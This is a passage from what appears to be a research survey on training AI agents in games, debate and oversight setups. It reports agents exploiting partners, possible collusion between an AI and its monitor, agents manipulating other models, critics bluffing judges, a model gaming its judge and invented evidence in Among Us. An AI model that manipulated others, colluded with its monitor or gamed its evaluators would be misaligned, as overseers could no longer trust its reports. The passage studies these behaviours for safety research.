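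Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, even under naive training with an ordinary policy gradient. Training led to mutual defection instead when the agents played only other learning agents, or when they knew from the start of each game what kind of partner they had.

The explanation that Weis and colleagues propose has three stages, and they tested each one separately:

1. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies alone. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply, without any change to its weights.
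2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping most of the benefit.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more, and the pair ended up cooperating.

If an agent adapts during a game, its partner can pressure it. When both agents adapt and apply pressure, neither can keep an advantage. An agent that knows at the start whom it is facing doesn't need to adapt, so its partner can't pressure it this way.

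Whether naive training leads to defection also depends on the training partners. Piche and colleagues varied their agents' opponents, but only by using old copies of the same agent, and without the alignment term the agents still became greedy. Old copies of an agent that is becoming greedier are mostly greedy too. A random set of strategies also includes partners that reward cooperation and partners that punish defection, which gives the agent a reason to tell them apart.

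Weis and colleagues argue that their approach should suit language models, which already adapt to what they read in a prompt, but they did not train any. A broad set of partners is easy to generate for the prisoner's dilemma, where a fixed strategy needs only five numbers, but it is much less clear how to generate one for a game played in free conversation.

### Is steering other agents a safety technique?

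None of the shaping methods above directly rewards an agent for its partner's welfare, apart from the variants with altered payoffs. Cooperation appears when it pays. The next table shows what happened when a shaper met a naive learner, compared with what that learner would have earned from another naive learner:

| Method and game | Shaper | Partner | Partner in a naive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, prisoner's dilemma | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 |
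| ShapeLLM, prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ShapeLLM, chicken | 2.98 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| ShapeLLM, stag hunt | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.30 |

LOLA exploited its partner but still left it better off than another naive learner would have. ShapeLLM left its partner worse off in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One likely reason is that LOLA looks only one update ahead, while ShapeLLM can build up a partner's cooperation over several updates and exploit it later.

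Advantage Alignment does fairly well in this comparison. In both the item-splitting game and Trust-and-Split, every kind of partner that Piche and colleagues tested did better against an Advantage Alignment agent than against a greedy one. The Advantage Alignment agents did take more than their share from partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 to the partner's 37.1 in Trust-and-Split, but those partners would have earned only 17.5 against a greedy agent.

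Shaping is riskier when both sides do it. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape a naive partner without having to adapt to being shaped itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to agents pressing ahead because they expect the opponent to give way. In chicken, the ShapeLLM agent won because it quickly stopped swerving. Two agents using that tactic would crash and score −5 points each. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired shapers only with naive learners, so their results don't show whether two shapers would avoid crashing.

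Some newer methods influence other agents more directly. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains an agent to influence what others believe about it instead of how their weights change. This can help in simple mixed-motive games but is less reliable in games where players have hidden roles. Changing other agents' beliefs for one's own benefit is close to manipulation, even if the result is cooperation.

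Cooperation between the players can also harm people outside the game. Two pricing agents that reciprocate would keep prices high at the customers' expense, and an AI system might learn to return favours to the AI monitor that is supposed to report it. These experiments measure only the players' payoffs, which are not enough to tell such collusion from cooperation that benefits everyone. Zero-sum debates and attack games avoid much of this problem because their players can gain little by cooperating with each other.

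The case for Advantage Alignment as a safety technique is that a company could adopt it out of self-interest, because its agents would earn more with each other than greedy agents do and lose little to greedy outsiders. The method needs the other agent's advantages only during training, and a company has these when it trains copies of its own model. But a company whose agents mostly met naive learners would have even more reason to use an exploitative shaper. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, honest cooperation earns 3 points a round, and their shaper earned almost 4.

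## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners: Melting Pot and Concordia

Agents that learn to cooperate during training may learn to cooperate only with one another. Piche and colleagues tested their reciprocating agents with several other kinds of partner, but a deployed agent will also meet systems from other developers, whose behavior nobody can list in advance. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) argues that unless researchers test agents with unfamiliar partners, they may mistake the agents' growing dependence on one another's behavior for progress.

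A strict test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners keeps some partners out of training, just as image classifiers are tested on images they have never seen. Cross-play between checkpoints, which Kenton and colleagues used in their mathematics debates, doesn't test this kind of cooperation because both players come from the same training run.

### Separating the game from the other players

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced a collection of such tests. Each one combines an environment (the map, objects and rules) with a background population, ready-made agents that take some of the places in the game. Developers can train their agents in the environment for as long as they like, but never with the background population. In the test, the trained agents join the background agents and stop learning. Their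 score is their average reward, not counting the background agents' rewards.

Each agent is part of the others' environment, so a new background population creates a new test without a new game. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 environments and about 85 tests. Leibo and colleagues trained the background agents by reinforcement learning, often using special rewards to produce a particular kind of behavior, for example by rewarding an agent only for cleaning.

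Three kinds of test matter most here:

- In a resident test, the trained agents outnumber the background agents. This shows whether their cooperation survives the arrival of a few strangers.
- In a visitor test, the background agents are the majority, and the newcomers have to work out the local conventions and fit in.
- In a universalisation test, copies of a single policy take every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

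Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car maker to explain the need for different proportions. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

### Clean Up

In the Clean Up environment, seven players earn one point for each apple they pick. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river that steadily fills with pollution. As the river gets dirtier, the apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it. Everyone benefits from a clean river, but each player earns more if someone else does the cleaning.

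Leibo and colleagues trained seven separate networks together in this game. In one version each agent learned from its own reward, and in the other, which they call prosocial, the agents shared their rewards. The table gives the average reward per trained agent for V-MPO, one of the three learning algorithms they tried:

| Partners | Own reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agents it trained with | 0.0 | 188.6 |
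| Visiting four agents that nearly always clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Hosting three agents that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Hosting one agent that cleans if another does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| Copies of one policy in every place | 0.9 | 13.5 |

The selfish agents earned nothing together, but they earned a lot when placed among background agents that kept the river clean, because all they had to do was pick apples. Leibo and colleagues consider this the right response in that test, since the river gets cleaned anyway. A high score therefore means that an agent did well for itself among those partners, not necessarily that it was cooperative.

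The prosocial agents did far better with each other, but lost most of their reward when three of the seven players refused to clean. They also did badly when all seven players were copies of one policy, probably because the original seven had divided the work, with some cleaning the river and others picking apples. Seven copies of the same policy would leave either the river uncleaned or the apples unpicked.

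### Good with familiar partners, poor with strangers

Clean Up was unusual because only the prosocial agents learned to play it much better than chance. Across the whole collection, prosocial agents did worse in the tests than selfish ones, though their partners in the background population usually earned more.

Leibo and colleagues blame overfitting for the prosocial agents' poor results. The agents learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Greedy agents later exploited the language models that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards in a similar way.

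But exploitation can't be the whole explanation. In the stag hunt, prosocial agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE earned 41.6 with their training partners, compared with 29.5 for the selfish version. When they visited a population that hunted hares, they earned 2.4, compared with 26.4 for the selfish agents. They also fell behind, by 16.4 to 34.1, when they visited a population that mostly hunted stags and so posed little risk to them. The prosocial agents may also have learned to leave the work to others, a problem that Leibo and colleagues mention can arise when an agent is rewarded for the group's success.

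### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that used four Melting Pot environments, including Clean Up. Contestants could practise on 22 published tests. The organisers then scored 23 teams on 51 tests with background agents whose code the teams had not seen. Eight teams outscored the best of the earlier learning algorithms.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each environment instead of training its agents. It included search routines for finding a path and code for telling its own agents apart from strangers. Several learned entries did beat the earlier algorithms. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the rules of these games are fairly easy for a person to understand, so the team could watch its agents fail and fix the code. They expect training to have more of an advantage in games that are harder to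 understand.

Many of the high-scoring entries cooperated only with their own teammates. The score left out the background agents' rewards, and these agents often did poorly when a high-scoring team joined them, especially a team that used hand-written rules. In the Territory: Rooms environment, players claim parts of a map and can permanently remove one another. One recording shows two of a team's agents removing the only background agent and then dividing the land peacefully between themselves.

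The top two teams also ranked highly because of a few environments and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that they should have ranked teams within each environment, used more varied tests, and measured the welfare of everyone in the game. They had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between the two groups of players, and hadn't allowed for people writing the exploit by hand.

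Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to see which abilities the entries had. The organisers had labelled each test with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and estimated for each entry an ability $\theta_j$ to meet each demand $j$, plus a base rate $\rho$ for general competence. If a test makes $k$ of the seven demands, the model's predicted score is

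$$\rho^{\,7-k} \prod_{j \text{ present}} \theta_j$$

The best entries had high base rates, while some weaker entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues infer that the best entries gained much of their advantage in tests that did not require cooperation.

This result follows partly from the formula, which multiplies the prediction by $\rho$ for each missing demand. If a test makes two demands and an entry meets each with an ability of 0.8, raising $\rho$ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the predicted score from 0.38 to 0.50. Some demands appear in only a handful of tests, so an entry with a high average score will tend to get a high $\rho$ regardless of which tests it did well on. The low rewards of the background agents are better evidence that the leaders weren't cooperating.

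### Concordia: the same test in words

Melting Pot agents see coloured pixels and choose among a few movements. Concordia, a framework from Google DeepMind, applies the same test design to language. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page compares Concordia's worlds to tabletop role-playing games. An agent reads a description of its situation and writes, in ordinary sentences, what it tries to do. A language model acts as game master, decides what happens, and tells each agent what it can observe. Another model-based component turns the outcome into a score.

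The 2023 organisers and others ran a contest on this framework at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe its five environments:

| Environment | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt |
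| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub, which may be closed |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and the elders also have to win over their own villagers |

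The contestants did not train a model. All entries used Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, and contestants wrote the code around it. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

$$\pi = \text{LLM}(f(o))$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $f$ is the contestant's code. This code could store memories, do arithmetic, or ask the model a series of questions before it acted, up to a fixed number of calls. Using one model kept teams with more money from buying a better one. The contest therefore tried out an evaluation method from reinforcement learning on language-model agents, but it provides no evidence about training them by reinforcement learning.

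The agents could still overfit, because during the two-month development phase teams could submit an agent once a day, see its score and revise the code. The organisers then ran the final versions on 14 new scenarios, with changed times, places and numbers of players, and with background agents the teams hadn't seen. As in Melting Pot, some scenarios were resident tests and others visitor tests. Several contestants reported that their agents scored much lower on the new scenarios.

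### The first-phase leader falls behind

Twenty-five teams entered final agents. The organisers ranked them by Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a rating rises with each win and falls with each loss. The top five then played with one another, along with a baseline called the rational agent:

| Agent | Elo in first phase (rank) | Elo in cross-play (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |
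| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) |

MegaMind chose from several "expert" personalities to counter the agents it faced. The winner, cgcal, looked for common ground among the other agents while tracking its own expected profit. One agent's fall is weak evidence, but countering opponents may work better against the organisers' background agents than against other strong entries.

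The first-phase order was also very uncertain. On the usual Elo scale, MegaMind's 24-point lead means it should win about 53% of its comparisons with cgcal. Smith and colleagues recalculated the ranking with four other methods, mostly based on voting rules, and cgcal's first-phase place varied from second to thirteenth. The cross-play result is firmer, since every method they applied to it put the same three agents on top in the same order, although the voting rules placed MegaMind fourth instead of last.

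### Persuasion and norm enforcement

The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The agents averaged nearly 90% of the maximum in one scenario, but they did poorly in most scenarios. Only five entries clearly beat the rational agent.

To find out what made scenarios difficult, Smith and colleagues labelled each environment in advance with the skills they expected it to require, then estimated how much each label lowered scores. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's score by between 10 and 20 percentage points. They conclude that the agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled with persuasion and with enforcing norms. Persuasion also best separated the top agents from the baseline.

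Five environments are too few to separate these skills reliably. Smith and colleagues assign the eight labels to whole environments. Persuasion applies to every environment except Haggling, so its estimated effect on scores depends heavily on how Haggling compares with the other four. Coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to Pub Coordination, so we can't tell from the scores which of them caused the trouble there. The evidence supports the claim that some environments were harder for agents than others, but the diagnosis of particular missing skills is tentative.

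Smith and colleagues also take the lower scores as a sign that the tests measure cooperation. But the scores could be lower because the labelled scenarios are hard for some other reason, such as having more instructions to remember. Comparing them with equally long and complicated scenarios that need no cooperation would help rule this out.

### Who decides what is cooperative?

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their Melting Pot contest scored agents only on achieving their own goals. The Concordia contest also scored agents by their own returns, but its organisers tried to reward cooperation through the design of the scenarios. They sorted the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones and designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides.

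The measurement of cooperation depends partly on the organisers' judgement. In Labor Collective Action, joining the strike counts as cooperation because it benefits the workers as a group, though the boss might not consider it cooperative.

Designers can also misjudge which behavior will score best. In one of Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma tests, the background agents cooperate until someone defects, then defect against everyone for the rest of the game. Leibo and colleagues expected a visitor to do best by cooperating until near the end. The selfish agents scored between 24 and 33, and the prosocial ones only 8 or 9. The prosocial agents may have played badly for other reasons, but a test like this can't be relied on to reward cooperation.

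Some contestants in 2024 again looked for ways to favour their own side. One agent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and another changed its strategy when it suspected that colluders were present. They finished 20th and 23rd of the 26 agents in the first phase. A third contestant described an agent that manipulated other models by repeating their stated plans back to them with small changes. Trivedi and colleagues recommended adding up the rewards of everyone in the game, which would make it easier to spot an agent that gains at others' expense.

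### A language model as referee

In Melting Pot, software applies the rules identically every time. A language model acting as game master may produce different outcomes for the same action in two runs, or fail to account for an earlier event. Smith and colleagues do not measure how much these inconsistencies affected the scores. They could be measured by giving the game master the same recorded actions many times and seeing how far the outcomes vary.

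Random variation of this kind makes the ranking less precise, but more runs would reduce its effect. A consistent bias is harder to deal with because agents can learn to exploit it, as some players in the debate experiments exploited their judges. The contestants had only one scored submission a day to find such a bias, and reinforcement learning would search for one much faster.

### Would the ranking hold with a stronger model?

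Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024. Smith and colleagues report that agents lost track of their goals, strayed from the behavior their code was designed to produce, and sometimes wrote irrelevant text. The researchers attribute much of this to the model. Some of the winning code may therefore have helped by compensating for Gemma's weaknesses. A stronger model might not need that help, so the ranking could change even on the same scenarios.

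Smith and colleagues have released the agents' code and the scenarios, so other researchers can check this by running the same entries with newer models. They should keep the original game master at first, because if they replaced it too, they couldn't tell whether a change in the ranking came from the agents or the game master.

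## Design choices that change the result

The experiments in the earlier sections differ in many ways at once, so it is rarely obvious which choice produced a result. This table compares who sets the reward and what each side knows:

| Experiment | Who sets the reward | Does the judge learn? | What each side sees | Who speaks last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues, reading | Judge model | No | Debaters see the story, the judge only their speeches | Neither debater |
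| Kenton and colleagues, mathematics | Judge model | No | All see the problem and the debate | Critic, unless there is a rebuttal |
| Wells and colleagues, mathematics | Judge model | No | All see the problem and the debate | Critic |
| Guan and Hou, prover and estimator | Oracle model and correct answers | The estimator does, the oracle doesn't | Both players see the story | Prover, by picking a subclaim |
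| Kirchner and colleagues, prover and verifier | Answer key and verifier | Yes | Verifier sees the problem and one solution | Prover |
| Liu and colleagues, attacker and defender | Safety classifier | No | Defender sees the rewritten request | Defender |
| Piche and colleagues, Trust-and-Split | Payoff table | No judge | Each player sees only its own hand until the round ends | Both request coins at once |

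This one compares the players and the measures of success:

| Experiment | Positions | Weights | Training opponents | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Assigned | Shared | Itself | Judge's accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Proposer chooses, critic opposes | Shared | Itself | Accuracy of solutions, judge's reliability |
| Wells and colleagues | Proposer chooses, critic opposes | Shared | Itself | Accuracy of solutions, judge's reliability |
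| Guan and Hou | Assigned claim | Separate | The other player | Estimator's Brier score, prover's reward |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Assigned, helpful or sneaky | Shared by both prover roles, separate verifier | Verifier, frozen in each round | Resistance to attack, ease of checking |
| Liu and colleagues | Assigned roles | Shared | Itself | Harmful answers, needless refusals |
| Piche and colleagues | Free choice | Shared | Itself and old copies | Payoff with copies and with greedy agents |

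A judge that learns needs labels from a source such as an answer key or another model. A frozen judge needs no labels during training, but its mistakes stay the same, so the players have time to find them.

The effect of shared weights is hard to isolate. AdvGame, for example, gives the attacker and defender separate weights but also changes the reward.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests how the source of the reward affects training. A small Qwen model trained in self-play on school-level word problems, with rewards from a judge that was the same kind of model. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment with the same algorithm and data, the researchers rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the judge did not overrate the answers any more than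 before.

The effect was weaker when a Llama model was both player and judge. Before training, the Llama judge accepted 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen, so the player had fewer judging mistakes to exploit.

### When an untrained critic helps

Debate's clearest gains came when the judge couldn't see the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic can also help a judge that sees everything. They trained no models. A proposer wrote a program for a contest problem or solved a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule for transforming coloured grids. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

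The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right and wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves them all is accurate 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts, first without a critic and then with one:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks for itself |
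|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the judge approved incorrect solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The drop matters for training because each wrong approval rewards a bad solution.

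Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show whether one matters more. Because they tested only five pairings, they call the explanation a well-supported hypothesis, and add that the two conditions may partly reflect general capability.

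A follow-up test that changed only the judge supports the condition about the critic's advantage. When the 122-billion-parameter Qwen judge replaced the 35-billion version, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge did much better without a critic (0.81 instead of 0.69) but about the same with one (0.84 instead of 0.83).

The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With the smaller judge, a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. The original prompt had told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which apparently led it to reject correct solutions when there was no critic.

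In a post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems and describe the split as a capability threshold for judges. The comments raise another possible limit, that a critic from the judge's own model family may miss the same errors as the judge. All five pairings in the table used models from one family, and the researchers said they would test others.

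Their results may also depend on the critic being free to agree with a solution. An untrained critic that endorses only some solutions gives the judge information just by choosing which ones to endorse. Kenton's critic rarely agreed by the end of training, so the judge could learn only from its arguments.

### Rebuttals with and without training

Elasky and colleagues also removed everything after the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases, and its score did not measurably change. But in Kenton's training runs, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge, though not the standard one.

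These results are compatible. The judges that benefited from a critic in Elasky's study could check claims themselves, as Kenton's standard judge could. Elasky's critics were also untrained and erred mostly by approving wrong solutions rather than inventing faults, so there were few false criticisms for a rebuttal to correct. Kenton's critic had learned to bluff the weakened judge, so the proposer had false criticisms to rebut.

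The rebuttals also differed in form. Elasky's proposer and critic wrote their final statements at the same time, whereas Kenton's proposer replied to the critic and had the last word. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to verdicts on untrained debaters and leave open whether rebuttals help in training. Showing the same judge a trained critic's attacks both with and without a reply would test this more directly.

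### Cheap substitutes for training

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so Arcadia Alignment's researchers approximated them with best-of-N selection, the method mentioned in the mathematics section. For each solution, they simulated a critic that draws $m$ critiques and keeps the one that most lowers the judge's score. They then simulated a proposer that draws $n$ solutions and keeps the one that does best against that critic. The study measured whether the chosen solution was right, whereas Khan and colleagues had used selection to study the judge's accuracy.

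The researchers generated a fixed pool of samples once and calculated the effect of any $n$ from it. If the pool has $N$ solutions, the one ranked $r$ from the bottom is chosen with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when $n = 1$ and an 18% chance when $n = 10$. Adjusting $n$ let the researchers vary the pressure on the proposer and critic separately, which is difficult in self-play.

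Adding a rebuttal made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but less accurate on proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. As with critiques, choosing the strongest rebuttal gave almost no further benefit. A follow-up analysis posted with the results suggests that extra critiques are useful mainly for averaging. The judge's average score over several ordinary critiques was a much better guide than its score after a single one. Searching for the most damaging critique usually helped little.

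Selecting the best of several critiques is a poor test of whether training a critic helps, because it can only pick from critiques the model already writes. On five of ten programming problems, the stronger critiques improved accuracy because they contained a worked counterexample, an input on which the program fails. On another problem, even the critic that chose the best of ten critiques found no valid counterexample. Training might teach a critic to look for counterexamples more reliably.

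The study also left out features that real training would probably include. The debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic often listed several faults and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. The judge answered with a single word without reasoning first, although letting it reason changed little on programming problems. Stronger selection also relies on fewer samples, which makes small effects harder to detect. The main results cover only 28 questions, partly because sampling a full debate with rebuttals cost about $500 per question.

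### Persuasion or truth as the objective

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) changed what the debaters were rewarded for but kept the debate format fixed. They evolved prompts without changing the model's weights. Each prompt described a strategy, such as citing statistics, flattering the opponent or inventing data. The 35 starting prompts competed in debates about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. In each generation, the researchers dropped the worse half and had a language model write variations on the rest.

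In the persuasion version, a prompt rose in the rankings by winning debates, and each prompt had to argue for both the right and the wrong answer. In the truth version, two prompts debated each other but were scored as a team based on whether the judge chose the right answer.

After 20 generations, the researchers compared accuracy on the training questions with accuracy on new ones. The drop in accuracy was smaller for the persuasion prompts than for the truth prompts in 83% of the conditions, by up to 13.9%. The conditions covered models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and sets of 3 to 100 questions. At 32 billion parameters and 100 questions, the truth prompts had a 1.6% advantage.

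This result doesn't establish Reedi and colleagues' suggestion that persuasion teaches better reasoning. With three training questions, a truth score can easily reward prompts that happen to suit those three answers. A persuasion score does this less easily because every prompt has to defend both answers to a question. A smaller drop can also come from lower training accuracy. The persuasion prompts often did have lower training accuracy than the truth prompts, though they frequently matched or beat them on new questions.

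The comparison also changed what was scored, since the truth score applied to a pair of prompts and the persuasion score to a single prompt. Scoring each prompt by the judge's accuracy across many different partners would help separate the effect of this change from the effect of rewarding truth instead of persuasion.

Kenton and colleagues also found a smaller gap in performance between training problems and new ones when the reward came from a judge rather than an answer key, and they don't know why. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning, since a trick that fools the judge on one problem may also work on others. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only objective because it can encourage deception. In one of their runs, the deceptive prompts overtook the rational ones in the last two generations.

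### Rewarding a message by its effect

When several agents talk before a decision, it is hard to tell from the final result which message helped. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and Sadigh, 2025) studies this problem in a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a set of rooms while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect.

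The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and asked each crewmate after every message whom it would vote for. They used supervised training to teach crewmates to name the true imposter, which they call listening. They also gave the speaker a reward for each message:

$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

$B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If three crewmates assign 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6. An imposter being trained earns the negative of this amount.

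Crewmates trained to listen and rewarded for speaking won twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the listening training. Crewmates that had learned to listen already tended to share their suspicions without a speaking reward.

The speaking reward depends on the imposter's true identity but not on whether the message is true. Crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the actual imposter, because a false sighting gets the same reward as a real one if it has the same effect on the listeners. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend work on rewarding truthfulness.

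Training partners also mattered. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on saying nothing and voting out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter that knew the convention or with a crewmate that didn't. The researchers prevented it by freezing one crewmate during training, so the others had to work with a partner that didn't change along with them. Similarly, Piche and colleagues used old copies of their agents as opponents to stop the agents from becoming greedy together.

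*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes an environment where researchers can assign rewards to individual players, roles or whole sides. This would let them compare ways of giving credit within the same game.

### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

Many debate studies measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for training, because it depends on how often the current model happens to argue for the truth. They propose the agent score difference:

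$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the agent's answer when the agent argues for the true answer, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability it gives when the agent argues for the false answer. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1.

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to a consultant's answer when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. The agent score difference is $\log(0.8) - \log(0.6) \approx 0.29$. If the consultant lies a tenth of the time instead of half the time, the average probability the judge gives the true answer rises from 0.6 to 0.76, although the reward for lying and the agent score difference stay the same.

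A judge that believes everything would usually be right on school-level word problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. But the judge's agent score difference would be zero, because it would reward lies as much as the truth.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on Brier scores, which simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge working alone, 1.23 for a single argument with no opponent, and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions. Questioning a consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. The experiment used 100 questions and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents lied only because their prompts told them to, and models that are bad at lying would make any method look safer than it is.

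The two versions of the measure can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example of a bluffing critic, the judge went from accepting 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones to accepting 30% and 10%. With these rates as probabilities, the logarithmic version rises from 0.81 to 1.10, while the non-logarithmic version falls from 1.0 to 0.4. If the judge's acceptance is the reward, the non-logarithmic version is the better guide to learning, because the policy gradient depends on differences in reward, not their ratios.

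### Stable win rates and single seeds

In self-play, both players can improve while their win rates stay the same. Cross-play can reveal this improvement by matching new versions of the players against old ones. Suppose a proposer and a critic each win half their debates, and then both improve by the same amount. They still each win half, but the new proposer might beat the old critic 70% of the time, and the new critic might do equally well against the old proposer.

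Kenton and colleagues compared checkpoints spaced 5% of the training run apart. If the players had been cycling slowly through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, each checkpoint would have kept beating the one before it, which would have looked like endless improvement. That didn't happen, which is some evidence against a slow cycle, but the comparison could have missed a cycle completed within 5% of training.

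Sarkar and colleagues used a more demanding check. They trained new imposters to beat the current crewmates, then trained new crewmates against those imposters, and repeated this several times. The crewmates' win rate settled at 51–56%, depending on the random seed. A strategy that worked only against familiar imposters would have lost much more often once the imposters adapted.

An experiment with one seed can show that a behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs. Wells's single-seed experiment, for example, shows only that a critic can learn to bluff. If a quarter of training runs fail, as in Piche's Trust-and-Split experiment, a single run will succeed 75% of the time, and three runs will all succeed 42% of the time. Three successes in three runs are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

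Testing one trained model on more questions gives a more precise estimate for that model but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Three seeds can be enough when the effect is large. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge's pass rate rose by 22 percentage points, and its standard deviation across the three seeds was only 1.6. A two-point difference, like the one between Kenton's debates and the version without a critic, is much harder to distinguish from variation between runs.

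## From small networks to language models, and from games to other tasks

An experiment in a game tells us something about AI safety only if part of the result also holds elsewhere. Researchers call this transfer, and the word covers three separate claims:

- The same failure recurs. For example, language models learn to defect in games where small networks did.
- The same remedy works. A method that stopped small networks from defecting also stops language models.
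- The trained disposition persists. An agent that learned to cooperate in one game goes on cooperating in other tasks.

There is strong evidence that failures recur, mixed evidence that remedies work, and limited evidence that dispositions last. The evidence on failures and remedies matters mostly for the step from small networks to language models, and the evidence on dispositions matters mostly for the step from games to other tasks.

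### What a language model brings with it

A small network's final strategy comes almost entirely from the game's rewards. A language model's strategy also depends on habits it learned from human text, which includes many textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma.

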